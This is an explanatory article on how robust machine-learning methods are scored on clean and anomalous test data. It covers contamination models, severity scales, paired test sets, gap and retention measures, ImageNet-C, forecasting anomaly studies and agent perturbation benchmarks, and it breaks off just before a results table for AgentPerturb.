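# Comparing robust learning methods on clean and anomalous test data: scores, gaps and reporting

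## What clean and anomalous test conditions are

In machine learning, a robust method is a way of training or running a model so that its predictions stay accurate when some of the data are corrupted, unusual or different from the training data. For example, a photograph may be blurred, an electricity meter may record zero for a day, or a person labelling pictures may call a cat a dog. To check whether a method is robust, researchers score it on both clean and anomalous test data. A clean test set contains cases from the normal conditions the designers intended, with reliable reference answers. An anomalous test set contains cases in which the input, the reference answer or both depart from those conditions in a stated way.

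### Data, error measures and the word "robust"

Developers divide their data by use, and the European Union's AI Act legally defines each part, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Training data are used to fit a system's learnable parameters, the numbers inside the model that learning adjusts. Validation data are used to tune whatever learning does not adjust, such as how long to train. Testing data provide an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. If a developer uses the test set to choose between versions of a model, the evaluation is no longer independent, and the test score overstates how well the chosen version performs.

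The correct answer against which researchers score a prediction is the target. Where the answer is a category, the usual score is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. Where it is a number, there are two common measures of error. For $n$ cases with targets $y_i$ and predictions $\hat{y}_i$, they are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2,$$

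the mean absolute error and the mean squared error. Squaring gives large misses much more weight. If five forecasts miss by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the MAE is 2 and the MSE is 8; the single bad forecast supplies 60% of the first figure and 90% of the second.

"Robust" is harder to define. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, takes its definition from an international standard: a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The definition doesn't specify which performance or which circumstances. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that a claim of robustness can't be tested until it specifies both the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what". For example, "keeps its accuracy on photographs with added fog" can be tested. The relevant performance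 and circumstances depend on the use. A filter that selects safe videos for children needs to maintain the share of selected videos that are harmless, and blocking a few good ones matters little. A self-driving car needs protection against deliberate attack, while an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may not.

### The contamination model

A distribution, in statistics, describes which cases occur and how often. Distribution shift means that the cases a model meets in use come from a different distribution than its training cases. The shift can be total, as when a hospital replaces its scanner and every image changes, or it can affect only some of the cases. For the partial kind, statisticians mostly use a model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964:

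$$P_p = (1-p)P + pQ.$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of ordinary cases, $Q$ is the distribution of anomalous cases, and $p$ is the anomaly rate. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) describes a model in which each case independently comes from $P$ with probability $1-p$ and from $Q$ with probability $p$. A clean test set is a sample with $p = 0$, and an entirely anomalous test set is a sample with $p = 1$. In real use, $p$ lies between these values, often close to 0.

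In work on language models, "contamination" usually means that test questions have leaked into the training data. Such leaks inflate scores and are unrelated to the mixture described above.

The effect of contamination on a fitted model can depend on the loss function. Suppose a household uses 100 units of electricity every day, and its meter has a 5% chance each day of failing and recording 0. Among 1,000 daily records, the expected number of faulty ones is 50, and in about 95% of samples the actual number falls between 36 and 64. *Lecture Notes* (2019), on robust learning theory, distinguishes this from a design in which the number of outliers is fixed in advance. Suppose the forecast is a single constant fitted to these records, 50 of which are faulty. The constant with the lowest MSE is the mean, $0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 0 = 95$, and the constant with the lowest MAE is the median,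 100. On clean test days, the mean is 5 units too low and the median is exact.

*RobustTSF* (Cheng, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a study of forecasting from contaminated series, derives a more general version. When anomalies shift the training targets by a constant or replace them with a fixed value, and the anomaly rate is below one half, minimising MAE, unlike minimising MSE, still leads to the model that clean data would have given. The argument requires the forecast's absolute errors against the true and anomalous values to add up to a constant, which holds as long as the forecast lies between those two values.

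A description of corrupted data needs the type of corruption as well as the rate $p$, and the type sometimes matters more. In *Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation*, Leeney, Handley and colleagues (2026) corrupted the training labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in two ways. First, they replaced 60% of the labels with a class picked at random. Since the random pick is sometimes the right class, about 54% of the labels ended up wrong, and an ordinarily trained classifier still reached 81.2% accuracy on clean test images. Second, they relabelled 60% of each of four classes as a look-alike class, such as cats as dogs and trucks as cars. Only about 24% of all labels were now wrong, yet accuracy fell to 63.6%. Random errors are spread across the classes and partly cancel, but the look-alike errors in a class all favour the same wrong label, so at that rate most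 of the cats in the training data are labelled "dog".

It also matters whether the anomaly rate is per reading or per window. Forecasting researchers commonly state it per reading, but the model takes in a window of many readings at once. With windows of 16 readings and an anomaly rate of 10% per reading, only $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%, of the windows contain no anomaly. Position within the window matters too. Cheng and colleagues placed missing readings at a rate of 20% in the training inputs of a road-traffic series. Missing readings at the start of the window raised the test MAE from 0.194 to 0.204, while those at the end, next to the value the model has to forecast, raised it to 0.251.

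### Four combinations of training and test data

Contamination can enter the training data, the test data, both or neither.

- **Clean training, clean test.** This is the ordinary benchmark: a classifier learns from correctly labelled photographs, and researchers score it on fresh ones of the same kind.
- **Clean training, anomalous test.** An image model that learned from clean pictures has to cope with the fog, snow and frost of ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. *Beyond Clean Data* (2026) describes this set-up for models that go on adapting while in use.
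- **Contaminated training, clean test.** The CIFAR-10 experiment of Leeney and colleagues belongs here, with wrong labels in training and 10,000 clean images for the test.
- **Contaminated training, anomalous test.** Cheng and colleagues let anomalies into both parts of an electricity series when they compared their method with ARIMA, a classical forecasting technique that they refitted at every step.

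Researchers normally test robust fitting, meaning learning from dirty data, on clean data to see whether the model has learned $P$ despite $Q$. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) gives an engineering example, in which a model predicts the strength of concrete that has cured for 28 days. Gligić and Farahi contaminated the training data with samples that had cured for seven days or less, removed curing age from the inputs so that the model could not use it to identify those samples, and tested on 125 clean samples. With 60% contamination, training on squared error gave a test MSE of about 0.76. The Huber loss, a standard robust alternative that limits the influence of large errors, gave 0.77. It did not help because the young concrete's strengths were systematically too low without producing large errors. The paper's own method reached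 0.58, though results varied considerably between runs and the method was given exact labels of which samples were contaminants for a fifth of the training set.

Results like these do not show how the same model would handle an anomalous input in use. A classifier can learn well from mislabelled photographs and still fail in fog, because nothing in its training dealt with fog. In *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies* (Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk, 2025), RobustTSF trained on clean traffic data had an MAE of 0.19 on a clean test and 0.86 on a test where anomalies continued into the forecast period. Good performance on anomalous tests also does not show that a method can learn well from flawed training data. The paper's own method, designed for anomalous tests, had a higher error than RobustTSF when trained with 30% missing values and tested on clean data.

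The fourfold scheme doesn't show whether the validation data also contains anomalies. Cheng and colleagues added anomalies to both the training and validation sets, then used the validation set to choose when to stop training an ordinary model. With 30% of readings shifted by a constant, the chosen model had a test MAE of 0.252, compared with 0.222 at the best point in training. Some of that difference would probably remain with a clean validation set, because they identified the "best" point using the test scores.

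### What an anomaly changes, and which answer is then right

An anomaly in a test case can affect the input, the target or both, and the correct answer depends on which it affects. One example is a model that forecasts how much money people will withdraw from a cash machine tomorrow.

When an anomaly affects only the input, the target doesn't change. For example, a logging error that puts a false spike in last week's demand record doesn't change what customers will buy tomorrow, so a good forecast should be the same with or without the spike. Likewise, adding artificial snow to a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label, "dog".

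If only the target is anomalous, the input is sound but the recorded answer is wrong. For example, someone may have mislabelled a photograph, or a machine's counter may have failed on the day the model had to forecast. The model should still predict the true answer, and scoring it against the corrupted record would penalise a correct prediction.

In the remaining case, a real event changes both the input and the target. For example, a rumour about a bank sets off a run on cash, so withdrawals jump today and stay high tomorrow. The unusual target is correct, and a model that predicts a return to the normal trend is wrong.

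A logging error and a real surge in demand can look identical when the forecast is made. Suppose normal demand is 100 and the latest reading is 160. Tomorrow's demand will be 100 if the reading was a logging error and 150 if there is a run on the bank. A forecast of 100 has an error of 0 in the first case and 50 in the second, and a forecast of 150 has the reverse. If nothing else in the input distinguishes the two cases, no method can be right in both, and a test that includes only false spikes will favour models that never react to spikes. Whoever builds the test set therefore has to decide what the anomaly represents and state it.

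In a time series, a single bad reading, such as one from a faulty meter, can corrupt both a target and a run of inputs. The reading is the target for one window and then becomes part of the input for the windows that follow.

### Random corruption, natural shift and deliberate attack

Anomalies also differ in their source. Random corruption follows a chance process that the researcher can specify, such as noise of a given size on every pixel. For this kind of anomaly, the clean score is a classifier's accuracy on the original test data, and the anomalous score is its accuracy on the corrupted copies. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) calls these clean accuracy and robust accuracy.

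Natural shift occurs when circumstances change without anyone intending to mislead the model. For medical scans, Tamponi and colleagues mention differences in scanner model, patient size and radiation dose. Like many authors, they group noise and shift under the name "natural robustness". In testing, though, a researcher can generate random noise in any quantity but has to collect scans from another hospital to study shift. A new scanner may also push every image in the same direction, whereas noise would average out.

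In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the anomaly to make the model fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of such attacks, separates poisoning, which manipulates the training data, from evasion, which manipulates the inputs of a finished model. Evasion has caused a vision system to misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The catalogue does not cover ordinary inaccuracy, which involves no adversary.

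Huber's mixture is a poor model of attacks because it draws the anomalies from a $Q$ that does not depend on the sample or the method. *Error bounds of Median-of-means estimators with VC-dimension* (2024) sets out a stronger model, in which an adversary who knows both the clean sample and the estimation method may alter any cases, up to a fixed share of the total. Attacks in a test likewise have to be tuned to each model being tested. Inputs tuned against one model may be harmless to another, so a fixed file of attacked images can make the second model look robust only because nobody tuned an attack against it. Noise is not a substitute for an attack either, since Siedel and colleagues report from earlier work that training for robustness to one brings only limited or selective improvement in robustness to the other.

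## How matched clean and anomalous test sets are built

The most controlled way to build the two test sets is to collect clean cases and add an anomaly to a copy of each. The researcher then scores the model on both versions. ImageNet-C follows this design, as do most tests with artificial noise or sensor faults. The alternative is to collect cases that are already flawed, such as photographs from a foggy day. These are more realistic but rarely have a clean version to compare with.

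### Choosing the clean cases and the anomaly

Clean test cases have to work before anomalies are added to them. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested language-model agents that call software tools, for example to look up the weather or query a database. They ran every candidate task through the tool code and kept it only if the reference call produced the expected result. Recorded data are harder to clean. The cash-machine records that Ekstrand and colleagues used contain many zeros from periods when a machine was out of service. They calculate MAE and MSE with these zeros included, so their clean error reflects some anomalies that were already in the data.

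The anomaly needs a description exact enough for someone else to reproduce it. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) argues that each forecasting test case should come with a scenario, an explicit operation on the data and a measurable level of difficulty. For example, the scenario could be a stuck temperature sensor, the operation could be repeating its last reading, and the difficulty could be the number of hours it stays stuck.

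The position of a fault also affects the scores. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts each fault in a stretch of the series on which forecasts depend heavily, such as one near a change of trend, because a fault in a flat stretch would hardly affect the forecast. Its scores therefore probably overstate the damage from faults at random times.

### Severity scales

Benchmarks usually express severity as a level from 1 to 5, but a level does not correspond to a fixed amount of damage. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each level of 19 standard corruptions changes a photograph. One of their measures, peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the corrupted image with the clean one pixel by pixel, and a lower number means more damage. For elastic distortion, which warps the image, it was 14.4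 decibels at level 1 and 18.7 at level 3, so level 3 was milder. The lightest Gaussian noise (22.3) changed the pixels more than the heaviest JPEG compression (24.4), although a measure of visible difference rated the JPEG compression as stronger. A report is therefore more useful if it gives the measured strength alongside the level and names the measure.

A stronger anomaly is also not always harder to handle. Zheng and colleagues gave every alteration a strength score, and their software would not start a test unless the light, medium and heavy versions scored in that order. Average success fell from 97.9% on clean tasks to 86.9%, 72.4% and 49.1%, but not every type of alteration followed this pattern, because an agent can recognise an outright failure more easily than an ambiguous partial one. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) studied systems that work out a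 camera's path from its video. As they raised synthetic rain from level 1 to level 5, the error of one system, DROID-SLAM, fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres.

Testing at one severity cannot distinguish a model that declines steadily from one that holds up and then collapses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think*, found that neural networks' robustness was inconsistent across degrees of shift, and warned against drawing conclusions from only a few of them. The levels tested also need to be realistic. *CrowdCC* (2026), which concerns counting people in crowds, accepted a level of synthetic rain or snow only if its measured appearance fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real bad-weather photographs. This keeps the test plausible but leaves out the worst storms.

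### Checking the target

After altering the inputs, the researcher has to check that the reference answers are still right. In object detection, where the reference answers are boxes drawn around objects, elastic distortion makes them wrong because it moves the objects but not the boxes. Becker and colleagues point out that part of the measured loss therefore comes from the mismatch between image and annotation. Warping the boxes along with the image would correct this.

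An anomaly can also remove the information that the answer depends on. In the hardest part of ToolRobustBench, Zheng and colleagues deleted evidence from a tool's reply. They then asked a person to judge whether the original answer was still recoverable from the damaged reply in 60 of these tasks. It was at least partly recoverable in all 20 light cases, 14 of 20 medium cases and 7 of 20 heavy ones. The agents also had the user's original request, so the check may somewhat underestimate how often the answer was recoverable. Even so, a low score at the heavy level reflects the tasks as much as the agents. Across the seven models, only one of 48 heavy tasks of this kind had any successful answer.

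Some anomalies change the correct answer. If a tool times out, for example, the right response may be to report the failure and try again. Zheng and colleagues changed the expected result in such cases.

### Why the pairs should stay linked

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of lamps and 60% of shoes, and blur has no effect on it. It scores 84% on a clean set with 80% lamps and 20% shoes, and 66% on a separate collection of blurred photographs with the proportions reversed. The 18-point gap comes entirely from the larger share of shoes in the blurred set. If the two sets are instead built from pairs, so that both contain the same lamps and shoes, the gap is zero.

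More generally, write $\ell$ for the error on one case, $f$ for the model, $(x_i, y_i)$ for a clean input and its target, and $(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{y}_i)$ for the anomalous version. The paired gap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}_i), \tilde{y}_i\big) - \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)\right].$$

The two versions of a case differ only in what the researcher changed, so the average difference in score measures the effect of that change on those cases.

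Pairing also makes the estimate of the gap more precise, if each anomalous case is stored with the identifier of its clean original. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 clean cases right and 820 of their anomalous copies. If 95 cases went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the standard error of the 8-point gap is about 1.0 point. With two unrelated sets of 1,000 cases and the same scores, it would be 1.5 points. Readers can also use the identifiers to count the independent cases. In ToolRobustBench, each model produced 432 results with altered tool names and descriptions, but these came from 48 clean tasks, so they provide much less information than results from 432 separate tasks would.

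The last choice is the anomaly rate. The simplest option is to alter every copy, as Zheng and colleagues did, so that the anomalous test set contains no clean cases. With time series, some clean cases often remain without anyone noticing, because corrupting single readings at random leaves some windows untouched. Random corruption can also change the value to be forecast, which adds an error that no forecaster could avoid.

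### Three test situations in one forecasting study

Ekstrand and colleagues build their tests around the distinction between a false spike and a real surge. They test each model on normal series, on series with an anomaly only in the input, and on series where the anomaly continues into the forecast period. In the last case, they also add the anomaly to the target. Their own method, Co-TSFA, adds a penalty to ordinary training when a forecasting model's internal representation of a series changes by more or less than the target does.

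The anomaly has the shape of real disruptions in the cash-machine data, a quick rise and a slow return to normal:

$$a(t) = \frac{A\,t\,e^{-B t^{C}}}{Z},$$

where $t$ is the time since the anomaly began. Ekstrand and colleagues fixed $B = 0.385$ and $Z = 90{,}409$, and drew $A$ and $C$ at random around 74,120 and 0.806. They then multiplied the curve by the series' mean and added it to the data. At the central values, the curve peaks at about 1.0 on day 4, so a machine that normally pays out 100 units a day pays out about 200. The excess falls to 45 units after two weeks and 6 after thirty days. The curve cannot represent a permanent change, such as a factory closure that removes demand for good, and the paper says so.

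For cash machines, the models received 128 days of data and forecast the next 64. An input-only anomaly begins in the first half of the input and has practically vanished when the forecast starts. A persistent anomaly begins 85% to 95% of the way through the input. Because these ranges don't overlap, a model can learn to ignore early anomalies and follow late ones. That rule would fail on a logging error from last night, which a forecaster should also ignore, but the test includes no such case.

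The cash-machine results show why three scores are better than one. TimesNet, an existing forecasting model, had an MAE of 0.232 on normal series, 0.276 with input-only anomalies and 0.369 with persistent ones. Adding Co-TSFA lowered these slightly, to 0.231, 0.268 and 0.357. Continuing TimesNet's training on persistent anomalies instead reduced the error on those much further, to 0.289, but more than doubled the error on normal series, to 0.504. With another model, PAttn, adding Co-TSFA slightly raised the error on normal series and on those with input-only anomalies.

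The differences are much larger on road traffic, where Ekstrand and colleagues trained Co-TSFA and RobustTSF on clean data. RobustTSF's error more than quadrupled from normal series to those with persistent anomalies, while Co-TSFA's MAE rose only from 0.155 to 0.206. With input-only anomalies, the MAE was 0.514 for RobustTSF and 0.186 for Co-TSFA. Co-TSFA's training had included curves from the same family as the test anomalies, while RobustTSF was designed for clean test data.

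When bad readings are isolated, the better method depends on the kind of anomaly and where it occurs. The table gives the MAE on traffic when 30% of the readings are anomalous in either the test data only or the training data only. The results for anomalous training data are from the paper's appendix.

| Anomaly | In test data: RobustTSF | In test data: Co-TSFA | In training data: RobustTSF | In training data: Co-TSFA |
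|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | 0.345 | **0.304** | 0.203 | **0.181** |
| Missing value | 0.605 | **0.481** | **0.235** | 0.298 |
| Gaussian spike | **0.787** | 1.065 | **0.196** | 0.354 |

A study that injected only constant shifts would recommend Co-TSFA, and one that injected only Gaussian spikes would recommend RobustTSF.

For electricity demand, Ekstrand and colleagues report results only for models trained on contaminated data. After training with persistent anomalies, the two methods had similar results on clean tests (0.218 for RobustTSF, 0.215 for Co-TSFA) but very different ones on persistent anomalies (2.785 for RobustTSF, 0.394 for Co-TSFA). These figures need some caution because, in the same table, Co-TSFA's traffic errors on input-only and persistent anomalies match those from the clean-training experiment to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for separate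 training runs.

In TS-Fault, Zhao and colleagues left the forecast target unchanged for all four fault types, so the model always has to forecast the future as if no fault had happened. That suits a frozen sensor, but two of the types represent lasting changes, such as a power grid going into emergency operation, which would normally continue into the forecast period. The ranking of the 21 models tested stayed much the same under passing faults but changed under lasting ones. Some of that change may come from penalising models that correctly followed the new conditions.

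### Photographs with natural flaws

*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) introduced VizWiz-Classification, a test set of 8,900 photographs that blind people took with their phones to find out what was in front of them. Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 image classifiers on it. The best classifier reached 57.2% accuracy on all the photographs, 59.7% on the clean ones and 51.8% on the corrupted ones. Across the 100 classifiers, accuracy was 6.7 to 12.8 points lower on corrupted photographs than on clean ones.

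The clean and corrupted photographs are different pictures, so this gap mixes image quality with content. A prediction counts as correct if it names any of the labelled objects in the picture, and about a third of the photographs have more than one. If the clean photographs happen to contain more objects, they are easier to classify correctly. The two groups also overlap. Of the 7,147 photographs with quality labels, 3,949 count as clean and 5,193 as corrupted, so at least 1,995 are in both. This can happen because five people judged each photograph and either verdict needed only two of them. The overlap probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

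Results for single flaws are even weaker evidence. Obscured photographs had the largest gap, 17.5 points, but there were only 169 of them. A photograph can also be blurred, tilted and badly framed at once, which makes it hard to attribute a gap to any one flaw.

Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, found a similar pattern with newer models and 1,859 photographs of household products, also from blind people. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of products in flawless photographs, 75% in flawed ones and 69% in those with several flaws. The flawless and flawed sets again contain different photographs. Garg and colleagues therefore examined quality and content together in a regression, which showed that rounded cans and panels of nutritional text also lowered accuracy. This helps, but a regression can adjust only for differences that the researchers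 recorded.

Natural data contain a realistic mixture of problems. The most common flaw in VizWiz-Classification is poor framing, which affects 3,755 photographs, and none of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions imitates it. A paired test can therefore show that a particular blur lowers a model's score by five points but leave out the flaw that the model's users meet most often.

### Whether synthetic anomalies predict natural ones

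Recent evidence suggests that synthetic tests can separate strong models from weak ones but are unreliable for choosing between close competitors. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. Across models, average accuracy on synthetic corruptions correlated at 0.759 with accuracy in real bad weather and darkness. They concluded that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute, which seems too strong given their results for single conditions. The correlation was 0.867 for snow but 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The study used only the middle severity level.

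In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models questions about videos with synthetic corruptions and about real driving footage shot in rain, snow, fog and at night. The published overall scores on the two sets correlate at about 0.87. But Gemma 4-31B beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in all four synthetic driving conditions and lost to it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in all four real ones. The real footage has different scenes and questions, as He and colleagues acknowledge, so the weather may not be the only cause of the reversal.

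These correlations compare models' scores on synthetic and real rain, not how much the rain lowers those scores. A model that is better in general will tend to score higher on both sets, even if its drop from synthetic rain doesn't predict its drop from real rain. Nobody can calculate the drop from real rain, because the real footage in GRAPE-Bench has no clean version.

A model's accuracy can even rise on synthetic videos while it falls on real ones. He et al. trained one model further on their synthetic videos, which in the best-known setting raised its accuracy on real footage from 76.7% to 81.1%. But at a high learning rate, increasing training from half a pass through the data to two passes raised synthetic accuracy from 85.7% to 87.4% and lowered real accuracy from 77.8% to 75.0%.

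The simulation method can change which system scores better. Thomas and colleagues compared DROID-SLAM with another camera-tracking system, DPVO. Under simple image filters, DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 comparisons. Under effects that took the scene's depth or physical structure into account, DROID-SLAM had the lower error in all 33. They then checked combined effects, such as rain with altered contrast, against real recordings. The same system had the lower error in the synthetic and real tests in rain and in winter, but not in the evening, when DROID-SLAM was ahead by 5.5 metres in the synthetic test and DPVO by 10.9 metres in the real one. Each condition had only one real recording, made on a different route from the synthetic test.

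Synthetic anomalies can also be too easy. *CAVE* (2025), which tests whether models notice odd things in photographs, reports that image editing often leaves traces, such as half an elephant, that a model can spot without understanding what is odd about the scene. For text, *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) compares artificial contradictions between documents with natural ones and finds the main scores equivalent, defined as within 20 points, on 27 natural cases. That margin is too wide to help choose between two models five points apart.

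## What the gap between the two scores measures

A model's accuracy on photographs taken in rain depends on how well it recognises objects in general and on how much the rain harms its accuracy. Subtracting the anomalous score from the clean score removes much of the effect of general ability. The difference, called the gap, is the usual measure of a model's sensitivity to an anomaly, but it can also be small because the model scores poorly even on clean data.

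### Gap, relative drop and retention

For accuracy or a success rate, let $A_{\text{clean}}$ be the clean score and $A_{\text{anom}}$ the anomalous score. Then

$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{anom}}, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{anom}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{A_{\text{anom}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Retention is one minus the relative drop. A classifier that falls from 90% to 72% has a gap of 18 points, a relative drop of 20% and a retention of 80%.

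For an error such as the MAE, a higher number is worse, so the subtraction runs the other way:

$$\text{gap} = E_{\text{anom}} - E_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{relative increase} = \frac{E_{\text{anom}} - E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}}}.$$

In the cash-machine tests of Ekstrand and colleagues, for example, TimesNet had an MAE of 0.232 on normal series and 0.369 on series with persistent anomalies. The gap is 0.137 and the relative increase is 59%. The relative increase has no units, which makes it easier to compare series measured on different scales, but it becomes unstable when the clean error is close to zero. A rise from 0.01 to 0.05 is a 400% increase, even if no user would notice either error.

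Researchers can score a classifier by its accuracy or by the complement, its error rate. The gap is the same size either way, but the ratios can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 95% to 90% and another's from 60% to 55%, a gap of 5 points for each. The relative drop in accuracy is 5.3% for the stronger model and 8.3% for the weaker one, so the stronger one looks more robust. But its error rate has doubled, from 5% to 10%, while the weaker model's has grown by only an eighth, from 40% to 45%. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the two scores used to calculate it.

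The gap is mainly useful for diagnosis. Suppose two classifiers each recognise 70% of objects in fog, but in clear weather one recognises 72% and the other 95%. Fog hardly affects the first model, which needs better training in general. Fog lowers the second model's score by 25 points, so making it more robust to fog could improve it a great deal. The anomalous score alone would not distinguish the two models. The model with the larger gap is still the better one to use, since it does equally well in fog and much better in clear weather.

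Siedel and colleagues recommend subtracting one score from the other because accuracy on corrupted data combines accuracy and robustness. Their measure is the relative drop with its sign reversed. Zero means that noise does not change the classifier's accuracy, and a negative value means that noise lowers it. The value can also be positive, because a classifier may misclassify an original image but classify some of its noisy copies correctly.

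They also choose the size of the noise so that any loss is avoidable in principle. They limit it to half the distance between the two most similar cases from different classes, so the noisy copies of one class never overlap with those of another and a perfect classifier could get them all right. For CIFAR-10, this allows every colour value to change by up to 27 on a scale from 0 to 255. Most anomalies have no such known limit. For instance, when Zheng and colleagues deleted evidence from a tool's reply, part of the gap came from tasks that had become practically impossible.

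### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C and two ways of scoring it. They altered the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, using 15 corruptions:

- three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse);
- four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom);
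- four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness);
- four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression).

Each corruption has five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these corruptions and supplied four others, such as speckle noise, for tuning.

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, had an average error rate of 92.3% under impulse noise and 56.5% under changes of brightness. To put the corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's errors by AlexNet's. For a model $f$, a corruption $c$ and severities $s$ from 1 to 5, the corruption error is

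$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

The mCE still rewards a model for general skill. The relative version therefore subtracts each model's clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

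The relative corruption error is the model's gap divided by AlexNet's gap, and the relative mCE is the average of this ratio over corruptions. Progress looked quite different under the mCE and the relative mCE.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
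| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter while the relative mCE rose slightly. JPEG compression shows how both can happen. AlexNet's average error on compressed images was 60.7%, 17.2 points above its clean error. ResNet-50's was lower, at about 46.7%, but 22.8 points above its clean error. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement on corrupted images and that robustness in itself had barely changed. DenseNet and ResNeXt did improve on both measures. DenseNet-121 had a lower relative mCE than ResNet-50 despite a slightly higher clean error, so clean accuracy does not explain its advantage.

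The conclusion about AlexNet and ResNet depends on measuring the loss in points. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 21.1%, and the published figures imply that ResNet-50's fell from 76.1% to about 39%. AlexNet lost 35 points and ResNet-50 lost about 37, so ResNet-50 looks slightly less robust. But ResNet-50 kept 51% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet only 37%, so ResNet-50 was clearly more robust when measured by retention, the share of clean accuracy kept. Relative mCE is easy to confuse with retention, but it is relative to AlexNet's gap, not to the model's own clean score.

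Both kinds of score remain in use. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines the mCE with an arbitrary baseline model in place of AlexNet. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compares 326 image models and uses retention on ImageNet-C to reduce the influence of clean accuracy.

Recent models do far better than the ResNets did. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces the image model of the same name, reports ImageNet-C scores of 19.6 for DINOv3, 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2 (lower is better). SigLIP 2 was slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images (89.1% against 88.4%), so its worse score on corrupted images must come mostly from greater sensitivity to the corruptions.

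However, a good ImageNet-C score has become harder to interpret. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models now learn from huge collections of web images, which already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A small gap may therefore show only that the model was trained on similar corruptions. They built a replacement benchmark with six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. Models with nearly the same ImageNet-C scores differed widely on the new benchmark, and the best ones matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

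### AgentPerturb

Language-model agents work through tasks in many steps, and an error in what they read early on can spoil everything after it. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for ten such agents. They altered one of four things the agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedure for the task, context carried over from earlier work, or the descriptions of the available tools. For each, they removed something needed, added something irrelevant or made something incorrect, which gives 12 families of perturbation.

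The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon contains long tasks across many software applications. Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks from each and paired every clean task with one altered version per family, so each model attempted 300 altered tasks per benchmark. One language model wrote the alterations, and another checked that each changed only one target, kept the same goal and left the task solvable. If an alteration removed necessary information, the agent could still succeed by asking a simulated user for it. In those cases, the gap also reflects whether the agent asks.

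The table gives the scores on clean and perturbed tasks, with the relative drop.

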